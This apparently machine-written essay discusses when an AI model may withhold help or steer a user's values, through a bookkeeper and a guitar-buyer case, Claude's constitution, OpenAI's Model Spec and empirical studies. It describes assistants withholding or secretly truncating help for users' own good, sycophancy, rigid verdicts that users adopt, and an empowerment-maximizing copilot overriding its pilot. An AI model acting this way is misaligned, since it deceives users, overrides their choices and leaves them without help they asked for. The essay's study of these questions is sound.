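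*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer set of trials on whether people keep trying. The 1,222 participants did tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers, so they miss the experience of working through a difficulty. Their warning about everyday use depends on the effect building up over time, but ten minutes is too short to show whether it does or whether it fades overnight.

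All of these experiments measured how well people work *without* AI. If the bookkeeper expects to always have an assistant and only cares about her spreadsheets, she loses little by copying scripts. Copying them does work against the aim she stated in March, but that alone doesn't permit the assistant to refuse to provide them.

### What Anthropic wants Claude to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants its AI assistant, Claude, to have. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, dates from January 2026 and was still on Anthropic's website in late November.

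Askell and colleagues discuss a case very close to the bookkeeper's. They say Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest, and that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it, but they treat the case differently if that person has said they want to get better at coding themselves.

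They don't spell out what Claude should do differently. The passage belongs to a broader account of helpfulness, which asks Claude to attend to five things:

- *Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. The bookkeeper wants a script that merges two spreadsheets.
- *Final goals* are the motives behind the request. She presumably wants correct accounts, so Claude should tell her if the same customer appears under two spellings. Becoming a better programmer may be another of her goals, but it probably isn't why she sent this message.
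- *Background desiderata* are standards she wouldn't think to mention. If she has been using Python, she doesn't want a script in another language.
- *Autonomy* includes the user's right to make decisions about their own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.
- *Well-being* means giving weight to how the user's life goes in the long term as well as to their immediate interests. If a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix the code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

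Respecting a person's autonomy and promoting her well-being usually call for the same response. Here, the bookkeeper is entitled to decide how to spend her afternoon, so autonomy seems to favor giving her the finished script. But if her skills matter to how her life goes, her well-being seems to favor making her write some of it.

Autonomy and well-being each support both teaching her and giving her the answer. She freely chose to learn programming, just as she chose to ask for the finished answer, and her well-being includes getting home on time and keeping her job. A general rule ranking autonomy above well-being, or the reverse, would therefore not settle what to do. The assistant needs to know which of her two decisions applies to this request.

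The test of reflective endorsement helps only a little with that. On reflection, she might be happy to rely on Claude for the monthly accounts but not for the small game she is writing at weekends. She might also decide that learning to program is no longer worth the trouble. Claude can't observe this reflection, so its best evidence is a sentence from two months ago.

Askell and colleagues warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, but they also warn against paternalism and moralizing, and they leave the balance to Claude's judgment. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The bookkeeper's message is clear on its own and becomes ambiguous only if the assistant remembers what happened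 in March.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This definition doesn't resolve the bookkeeper's case, because teaching her would help her act for herself, while giving her the script would respect her choice.

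*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says its model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally, aims for immediate approval or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if someone might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

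Suppose the assistant is 90% sure the bookkeeper would rather write the script herself if someone reminded her of her goal. Under OpenAI's rule, it may remind her, but it may not act as though she had already agreed. This rule seems right to me in principle, and it specifies more explicitly than Anthropic's passage does what an assistant may do with a guess about someone's reflective preferences.

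The revised Spec also covers using earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. The remark from March could therefore justify adding clear comments to the script and offering to explain it, but not providing only half a script. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. The angry email example has the same weakness, since a warning takes five seconds to read and almost nobody would object to one.

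Earlier in the year, OpenAI had explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) why its models should follow instructions at all. The company describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, developers or users. Training models to obey only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale, and the company would rather respect people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get one without having to justify the business first.

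This is a good reason not to lecture the tobacco entrepreneur, but it is weaker for the bookkeeper, because reminding her of her own goal doesn't impose OpenAI's morality on her. The chain of command also can't rank her two statements by their source, because both came from her.

### A rule against withholding help to steer people

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, object more firmly to withholding help. The researchers, from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, developed a method in which a language model writes its own training exercises from a document of principles and then grades its own answers. One principle is that a model should be "substantively and non-paternalistically helpful", making the risks of a request clear and then respecting the person's choice "rather than withholding help in order to steer them". That seems to rule out leaving gaps in the bookkeeper's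 script for her own good. Zhang and colleagues adapted their principles partly from Claude's constitution, so the similarities between the two documents are not independent support for either.

Their main document doesn't mention people who want to learn, but they also tested a version with more detailed rules, and one of those rules does. Under that rule, if a user has said they want to build their own skills, the model should help them do so "rather than only supplying the output". The word "only" makes this compatible with the rule against withholding, because a model can supply the whole script and also help the user understand it.

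The two versions performed about equally well in experiments that measured things like compliance with harmful requests, blackmail, and giving in when a user disputes a correct answer. These results are not evidence of which version would be better for a learner.

### A tutor and a coding tool

People don't call a piano teacher paternalistic for declining to play a student's pieces for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives a general account that would explain why. They argue that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, instead of simply matching a user's preferences. A system with a narrow job should meet that job's standards, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They think society will have to work out those standards together.

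Judging the request by the assistant's role gives sensible answers when the role is clear. Suppose a bookkeeper enrolls in an online course and asks its tutoring program for the finished script. The program may give her a hint instead, because that is what tutors do and she knew it when she enrolled. Suppose she then sends the same request to a coding tool that her employer pays for, an hour before the accounts are due. If the tool left out the last function so that she could practice, her employer would reasonably call it defective, even if she had once told it that she wanted to learn.

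TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* approves of a feature that puts ChatGPT in something like the tutor's role. Withholding the answer is easier to defend there than in the bookkeeper's case, because schools set homework so that students will learn from doing it, and teenagers are not yet adults. The bookkeeper is an adult who set her own homework and can cancel it.

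A tutor with a clear role still has to use judgment. A student who has been stuck for an hour may need a worked example more than another hint, and one who has already solved the problem may want the answer to check their own. A tutor who refuses both students is following a rule about tutoring but not teaching them very well.

Whether a homework answer is good depends on whether the student needs the answer itself or the ability to find it. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot scored better in practice but worse in the exam. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make homework sound simpler than it is. They list solving math homework among the narrow tasks for which people can often say how they would trade off values such as correctness and verbosity, so that a single score can represent a good answer.

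The role-based view is least helpful for a general-purpose assistant, which may be the bookkeeper's tutor one evening and her coding tool the next afternoon, in the same chat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant understands a person's values, which can take priority over their immediate requests, and doesn't assume that their preferences in one context carry over to another. The bookkeeper's wish to learn may well be the deeper value, which would favor teaching her. But applying a remark about learning to her month-end accounts may be the kind of unwarranted extrapolation they warn against.

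One possible solution is their suggestion that users select a "mode" to change which preferences a system follows. If the bookkeeper switches on a tutoring mode in the evening, she has chosen to have the assistant act as a tutor and accepted the hints that come with that, and she can switch the mode off at work.

Companies can also choose the assistant's role. Under Claude's constitution, a business that builds a product on Claude can restrict Claude's default behavior, so a school could set it up as a tutor that doesn't write essays. Setting up an assistant to do the work instead of teaching is more worrying, because a company may earn more if its customers never learn to manage without its coding tool. That gives it the kind of interest Mill distrusted in advisers. OpenAI says it intends to optimize its models' responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that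 doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had kept such a promise.

### How much one remark permits

Two months ago, the bookkeeper said, "I want to get better at programming." She didn't say whether she wanted hints, exercises or explanations, or whether she had work scripts in mind at all. She may never have heard that finished answers can slow learning down, and she didn't yet know how busy May would be.

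Her remark is enough to justify adding to what she asked for. The assistant can write the script in a style she can follow, explain the one line likely to puzzle her, and offer to go through the rest. It can also tell her what researchers have found about learning with AI. Most of this would be acceptable even if she had never mentioned learning, but it would then be more likely to annoy her.

The bookkeeper's remark only described what she hoped to achieve, so it doesn't permit the assistant to refuse the script or leave part of it out. To permit that, she would have to give an instruction about her later requests, such as "don't give me complete solutions, even if I ask for them". Alice and the psychiatric patients gave instructions of this kind.

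The learner should be able to cancel even a clear instruction to withhold answers just by saying "I need this today." If the assistant wrongly gives her a script, she loses one chance to practice and will probably have another next week, whereas she may miss a deadline if it wrongly withholds the script. Companies have reason to set stricter rules when a user may be in danger, but merging a spreadsheet doesn't carry that risk.

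A restriction might help her even if she can lift it with one sentence whenever she feels lazy, because mild obstacles sometimes work. Participants in the screen-time experiment spent less time on social media even though they could get around the limit by waiting or picking up another device. Having to type "just give me the code" might likewise make her stop and think, though it is a smaller obstacle than a phone limit, and typing it could easily become a habit.

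Repeated requests for finished code deserve more attention than a single request. Liu and colleagues describe a mentor whose student keeps asking for help with coding problems. Eventually the mentor realizes that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, and talks with them about practice and persistence. Liu and colleagues contrast this mentor with current AI systems, which give instant, complete answers and refuse only for safety reasons.

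The criticism is fair when an assistant never raises the subject. But the mentor in the story talks to the student, and doesn't start handing over incomplete code. The trials compare working with AI to working without it, so they can't show that refusing an adult who wants finished code would help her learn. She might get the code from another assistant. Her fifteenth request could mean she has lost interest in programming, is busy, or has slipped into a habit she would like to break. The assistant can't tell which from the requests alone.

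### Teaching her without telling her

An assistant that remembers what happened in March could start teaching the bookkeeper without telling her. It might leave the last function for her to write, or answer her request with a leading question. If this worked, she would become a better programmer and might be pleased.

She might also conclude that the assistant can't finish the script. The detailed rules that Zhang and colleagues tested forbid a model to water down an answer while implying that it is the best it can do. Silent teaching easily becomes that kind of deception. It is also a clear case of shaping, since the assistant is trying to change her abilities and habits by a method she doesn't know about. She can't object, or correct the assistant if it has misjudged what she wants. Some people would laugh on finding out and others would be furious, and the assistant can find out how she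 would feel by asking her.

Adding a short explanation beneath a complete script is much less troubling, because she can see it and skip it. It may not teach her much, though. The programmers who did well with AI in Shen and Tamkin's study had looked for explanations, and an unrequested one may not work as well.

Asking her is more honest, and it treats both statements as hers. The assistant could remind her that she wanted to get better at this and ask whether she would like the finished script or help writing it. But an assistant that asked this every time would be a nuisance, and Zhang and colleagues also want models to act on a reasonable guess when a question would burden the user more than it helped. If the assistant asks just before the accounts are due, she will choose the script. The assistant will then know what she needs that afternoon, but very little about whether she still wants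 to learn.

It would be better to give her the script first and then ask how she wants to handle such requests in future. She could then answer without the pressure of a deadline. She might say that she wants complete scripts for work and hints for her weekend game. The assistant would then know when it may hold back and how, which it couldn't learn from her remark in March, and she could change the arrangement whenever she liked. If she says that she has given up on programming, the assistant should stop bringing it up. If she ignores the question, it should keep writing her scripts and perhaps ask once more in a few months.

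## Claude users who hand over personal decisions

The bookkeeper wanted two things, but she knew what they were. Other people ask an assistant what they ought to do and then do it. Suppose a man asks Claude whether he should buy a $900 guitar. Claude tells him it would be an impulse purchase and that he should save the money. The next week he asks whether to reply to a woman who has canceled on him twice, and the week after that whether to apply for a promotion. He takes the advice each time. By spring he also describes the guitars he already owns as impulse purchases.

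He asked for all of those answers, so Claude seems to have had permission to give them. But he never asked it to change how much he values music, and he may not have noticed that it did.

### How researchers looked for people like him

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them without their noticing into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment for them that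 misstates their position.

Transcripts rarely show what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For value judgments, that potential depends largely on how much the user delegates. The researchers rate a conversation "none" if Claude helps the user clarify their own values, and "mild" if the user occasionally asks for its opinion on them. They rate it "moderate" if the user regularly relies on Claude for such judgments ("tell me if I'm a good person"), and "severe" if the user systematically hands over moral judgment. The man with the guitar would probably count as moderate, even if all the advice was good and he would agree with it after thinking it over.

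Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe."

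### How often it happens

Anthropic published approximate rates alongside the paper:

| What could be distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also vary a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of the total.

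Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase.

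The increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute it to those models. It happened over several months, during which the people who leave ratings may have changed, and users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems. Better models may also make fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people send feedback about them and personal conversations make up more of the sample.

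The study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't link the man's question about the guitar to his question about the promotion unless he asked both in the same chat. It also covered only Claude, and several of its researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic has since piloted a program in which three outside research institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data.

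### Verdicts on spending, dating and work

One pattern in the study closely resembles the man's case. Users asked Claude about their spending, dating, career, drug use, gaming and social media habits. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do, and set rigid rules without asking what mattered to them. Users replied with things like "you're right" and "I'll do it," and often adopted Claude's judgments and rules as their own. These conversations ran from about ten exchanges to more than 200. The quoted phrases are illustrations from an AI-written summary of many conversations, and the researchers warn that such summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

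Users who asked Claude for moral verdicts rarely pushed back. In Anthropic's account, they were "voluntarily ceding" their agency rather than being passively manipulated, and Claude went along with it when it could have redirected them.

Claude could have said, "Don't buy the guitar, because you told me you want to clear your credit card by June." That would have applied a standard the man already held and helped him do what he wanted. If Claude had given the same verdict because "a responsible adult saves first," it would have been supplying a new standard. Advice like that, repeated for months, can change what he wants, and asking about a guitar doesn't obviously permit that.

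Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About a quarter of those requests concerned work, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed too readily or praised too much, in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Claude's verdicts are therefore a poor source of standards. If the man argues for the guitar long enough, Claude may agree, and he may then mistake his own wish for an independent opinion.

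Anthropic used these results to create practice conversations for training newer models. It then tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models.

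Reducing sycophancy won't by itself stop people from handing over decisions. An assistant that bluntly tells the man not to buy the guitar isn't flattering him, and he might defer to it more readily because it seems frank.

### What a thumbs up can permit

Users' ratings don't suggest that they dislike having decisions made for them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential distortion was to beliefs, values or actions. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just that people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

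The ratings can't establish that people enjoy being disempowered, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Some of the advice may also have been good. A user who asks for a verdict, gets a sensible one and clicks thumbs up would add to this result without having been harmed.

Experiments give better evidence about assistants that agree with their users. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI models endorsed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than human respondents did. When people discussed real conflicts from their own lives with a sycophantic model, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In an earlier version of the paper, which reported two experiments with 1,604 people, participants still rated the sycophantic answers as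 better and trusted the model more. So people can approve of an answer partly because it agrees with them, even when it makes them less likely to repair a relationship.

PsyPost describes related experiments on political views. Some participants discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their opinions, others discussed it with one told to question them, and a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The validating chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average.

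In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training as a stand-in for human judgment. They gave Claude 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used the preference model to select from up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Training with this preference model therefore might not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't do much to fix it.

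A thumbs up is reasonable evidence that someone liked a conversation, but very weak evidence that they gave Claude permission to shape their preferences, because it comes after the advice and doesn't show what they were approving. The man might be thanking Claude for saving him $900, or for being kind about it. Neither would mean that Claude may keep setting his standards. If Claude has already changed those standards, his approval has the same defect as the contented Alice's.

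### How people feel after taking the advice

In about 50 cases, users came back and told Claude they had sent messages it wrote or coached them through, usually to a partner, an ex or a relative. Many regretted it. Typical remarks were "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." The study found signs of people acting against their own values in this way in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. That is probably an underestimate, because someone whose message ended a relationship may not go back and tell Claude.

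Ratings were also below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. Some of that drop is due to the method, because the researchers treated expressions of regret as a sign that this had happened, and people who regret something are unlikely to click thumbs up. People who had adopted false beliefs, by contrast, kept giving high ratings, and most still held those beliefs.

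In the main sample, the researchers found no confirmed cases of people adopting value judgments that weren't their own, but they caution that some may have occurred. The man who now thinks guitars are a waste of money has nothing in particular to regret, unlike someone who can point to a text message they wish they hadn't sent. The method is therefore worst at detecting the kind of influence that most needs the person's permission.

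*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial, run mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 60% of the control group, which suggests that "following advice" sometimes meant something as minor as trying a new recipe.

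But people followed serious advice as well. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the model suggested. Giving the model personal details about participants raised the overall figure slightly, from 74% to 78%.

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. This is only modest evidence against relying on such advice, because one short conversation may be too little to change someone's well-being, and a good decision about a job can take years to improve it. Still, the result suggests that people's willingness to follow an assistant is weak evidence of whether doing so helps them.

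Longer use may harm people's social lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. A majority chose a sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. In one study, people who had used it for three weeks were less satisfied with their real-world social contact. If something similar happened to the man with the guitar, he would have fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

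### Testing whether assistants leave decisions to users

Researchers can also test assistants directly. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They wrote tests for six kinds of behavior that they think support agency, and used an AI model to expand these to 500 simulated requests for each. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each answer by starting from ten points and deducting for specific faults. The table gives the average score of the 20 assistants they tested.

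| Behavior | What the test looks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the request leaves out | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unconventional values | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
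| Encourage learning | Guiding a user who has asked not to be told the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become a user's partner, adviser or similar | 37.2% |

The tests on important decisions resemble the man's question about the promotion, except that the user says they will act on the answer. In early trials the assistants nearly always declined to decide, so the researchers added arguments for deciding, such as the user being under stress. After that, a typical assistant expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. Anthropic's models averaged 61% on these tests and OpenAI's averaged 21%, though individual OpenAI models ranged from 2% to 49%.

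Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 23%, while Meta's averaged 56%. In these tests, a user with an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, must choose between honoring it and gaining something conventional, such as more money. An assistant loses points for steering the user toward the conventional option. So the Claude models of that time were the most likely to hand a major decision back to the user, but also the most likely to nudge people toward ordinary values. A man who spends more on guitars than most people would approve of might have reason to worry about that nudging, even if Claude always told him the choice was his.

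The six behaviors differ in whether an assistant should do what the user asks. On value manipulation and learning, an assistant does well if it follows the user's instructions. In the learning tests, the user explicitly asks for guidance without the answer, an instruction the bookkeeper never gave, and the typical assistant worked through the problem and then stated the answer anyway. On important decisions and social boundaries, an assistant must refuse the user's request to do well. Sturgeon and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the assistant knows very little about the user and that a close relationship with it could lead to overreliance. They accept that someone could reasonably argue the opposite about relationships. Someone could also reasonably argue it about decisions, since an exhausted person who has compared two similar flats for a month and wants someone to pick one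 may lose nothing by getting an answer.

The grading is also uncertain. When 468 people assessed some of the same answers, o3's grades matched their average judgment moderately well (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual people agreed with one another much less (0.32). o3's grades were closest to the human ones on deferring decisions and furthest from them on encouraging learning, where even experts might dispute what helps. Each test is a single message, so the benchmark can't detect whether an assistant's verdicts, each reasonable by itself, gradually lead a user to stop thinking for himself.

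Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten frontier models in October 2026 with a newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which uses six-turn conversations on topics from mental health to privacy. The models showed the desirable behaviors in 69% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53%, and they scored relatively low on supporting users' agency. Human experts agreed with the automated grader in 83% of the cases they reviewed. The two benchmarks measure different things, so we can't compare their scores to tell whether assistants have improved, but the newer models clearly haven't solved the problem.

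### Asking a priest or a doctor

The man could object that he is an adult who chose to ask, and that people have always taken their troubles to someone they trust. We don't usually think a parishioner loses her autonomy by consulting a priest.

Sharma and colleagues largely accept this. They say deference is not a problem in itself and that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. But they point out that a doctor has considerable potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls access to treatment and shapes what the patient believes about their own health. Medicine deals with this by training doctors in ethics and making patient autonomy a central principle. They think problems are more likely when people defer without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

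The objection is right about single questions. "Should I buy this guitar?" is a request for an opinion, and even Mill allowed people to offer advice freely. An assistant that replied only by asking the man what he valued would be withholding help he had asked for, supposedly for his own good, and he could reasonably find that patronizing. The scale in the Claude study is too strict here, since it rates a conversation as entirely free of this potential only if the assistant avoids imposing any judgment, a standard that many good friends would fail.

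Handing over many small decisions can be sensible too. In the study, some people who relied heavily on Claude asked it questions such as whether to shower or eat first, and one typical remark was "my brain cannot hold structure alone." Someone who finds it very hard to get started in the morning may be better off letting an assistant set the order of tasks, because that order has little to do with their values. The worry is that they may struggle when the assistant isn't available.

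The comparison with a doctor is weaker when the question is about values. A doctor knows more than the patient about what a drug does, but the patient decides whether the side effects are worth it. Claude may know more than the man about interest rates, but it has no similar expertise in how much a guitar should matter to him.

A priest does give advice about how to live, so that comparison is closer. But a parishioner has usually accepted the priest's religion already. She can find out what it teaches, hear other people dispute it and leave if she stops believing it. Anthropic publishes the values it wants Claude to have, but somebody who asks about a guitar probably didn't choose Claude for those values and may not know which of them influenced the answer. A priest who has heard the same question four times can also ask the parishioner why she keeps coming back, while an assistant may have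 no record of the earlier conversations.

Even so, refusing to give verdicts would have drawbacks. Some people told Claude they came to it because they couldn't find or afford a professional, and only 22% of those seeking guidance mentioned trying another source of support. Sharma and colleagues add that when someone is in acute danger, safety should come before concerns about empowerment. A woman whose partner has just strangled her needs someone to tell her plainly to get to a safe place and call for help.

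For everyday decisions, the man's request permits Claude to give an honest opinion, and its reasons should come from his own aims where possible. If Claude thinks he should save the money, it can explain that this would help him clear his credit card, as he wants to do, and that its answer would change if playing music matters more to him than being debt-free by June. He can then dispute Claude's premise as well as its conclusion. If Claude doesn't know his aims, it can first ask one question about them, which the assistants in HumanAgencyBench rarely did.

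He can also give broader permission. If he says "be strict with me about money until the card is paid off," he has named a standard and an end date, and Claude may hold him to both. Asking twenty separate questions about purchases shows only that he wanted twenty opinions, not that he wanted Claude to be strict with him.

He asks so many questions that Claude still has reason to raise the subject, as it did with the bookkeeper. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do with each other. Before giving its own view, Claude could ask him what he would decide. If he says he only wants verdicts, Claude should keep giving them and saying which of his aims they rest on.

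## An assistant that widens options without judging goals

Claude gave the man with the guitars a standard for spending along with its advice. Some AI researchers hope to avoid setting such standards by building assistants that take no view on what a person should want. Such an assistant would expand what people can do and let them choose among the options, just as a snowplow driver helps everyone on the road without asking where they are going.

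If this worked, the assistant wouldn't have to decide which version of Alice to satisfy, or whether the dinner guest had outgrown her ideal. It also wouldn't be trying to change anyone's values, so it wouldn't need permission to do so. But it is hard to define "able to do" precisely enough for a machine to maximize it.

### Measuring what a person can bring about

Many of these researchers use a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as follows:

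E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the current state of the world, A is a series of actions the person could take, and S′ is the state that results. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. I is mutual information, the amount by which learning the person's actions reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, including at random, so empowerment measures the most influence the person could have, whether or not they use it.

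Suppose eight levers each light a different lamp. Your empowerment is high because the lever you pull determines which lamp comes on. If every lever instead lit a lamp at random, just as many outcomes would be possible, but your empowerment would be zero.

In a deterministic world, actions settle the outcome, so the second entropy term is zero. The first term is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, which gives E(s) = log₂ N. Each doubling of N therefore adds one bit.

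Suppose a violinist has offers from eight orchestras, and an assistant describes her future only by which one she joins. She can reach eight outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she signs a contract she can never leave, she can reach only one outcome, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Losing a single offer would lower it by only about 0.2 bits, to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would therefore let an offer expire rather than help her accept one.

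### Blocks, doors and a lander that wouldn't land

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid, where a simulated person tried to reach a goal square past blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. When four blocks trapped the person in the middle of the grid, an assistant that increased their empowerment got them to the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, treating every square as a candidate, succeeded in half. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then stood waiting beside it, which gave the assistant no new clues. But when the inferring assistant had a shortlist of two squares that included the right one, it also succeeded every time, and took an average of 2.6 steps, compared with 4.8 for the assistant that increased empowerment.

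Twenty people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the pilot fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could change their inputs. Players landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that earned an extra reward for empowerment. The second copilot kept the craft steadier. But when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, so the copilot treated landing as a loss of options, just as the violinist's assistant treats signing.

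A year later, in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained software helpers to increase the number of states that another program, the leader, could reach. One helper learned to hold a door open by standing on a switch, so the leader could get to an apple. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward, possibly because the number of escape routes changes at every moment, while captures are rare.

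In another test, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short time ahead stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had few places to go inside. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way, presumably because the leader had time to walk in and out again. Looking further ahead wouldn't help if the leader couldn't get back out of the corridor.

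Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method work in more complicated settings. They measured "effective" empowerment, the influence a person's actions have given how that person behaves, rather than the most influence they could have. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game *Overcooked*, their assistant helped a simulated player score 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the player's rewards.

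They also proved a link between empowerment and getting what one wants:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the average reward the person would earn across all the goals they might have, β measures how consistently they choose better actions, and e is about 2.718. The result holds if the assistant looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable, and the possible goals are spread evenly. High empowerment then guarantees a decent average reward across all goals, but guarantees nothing about the reward for a particular person's goal. People's goals also aren't spread evenly. For example, violinists usually want to play, and hardly anyone wants to stand in one particular corner of a parking lot.

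### From counting states to counting goals

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as someone types. When the next few words of a program are predictable, typing them gives the programmer little influence over how it turns out. The researchers used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in existing programs. They then trained the assistant to continue only until the predictability fell below a threshold, so that it finishes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

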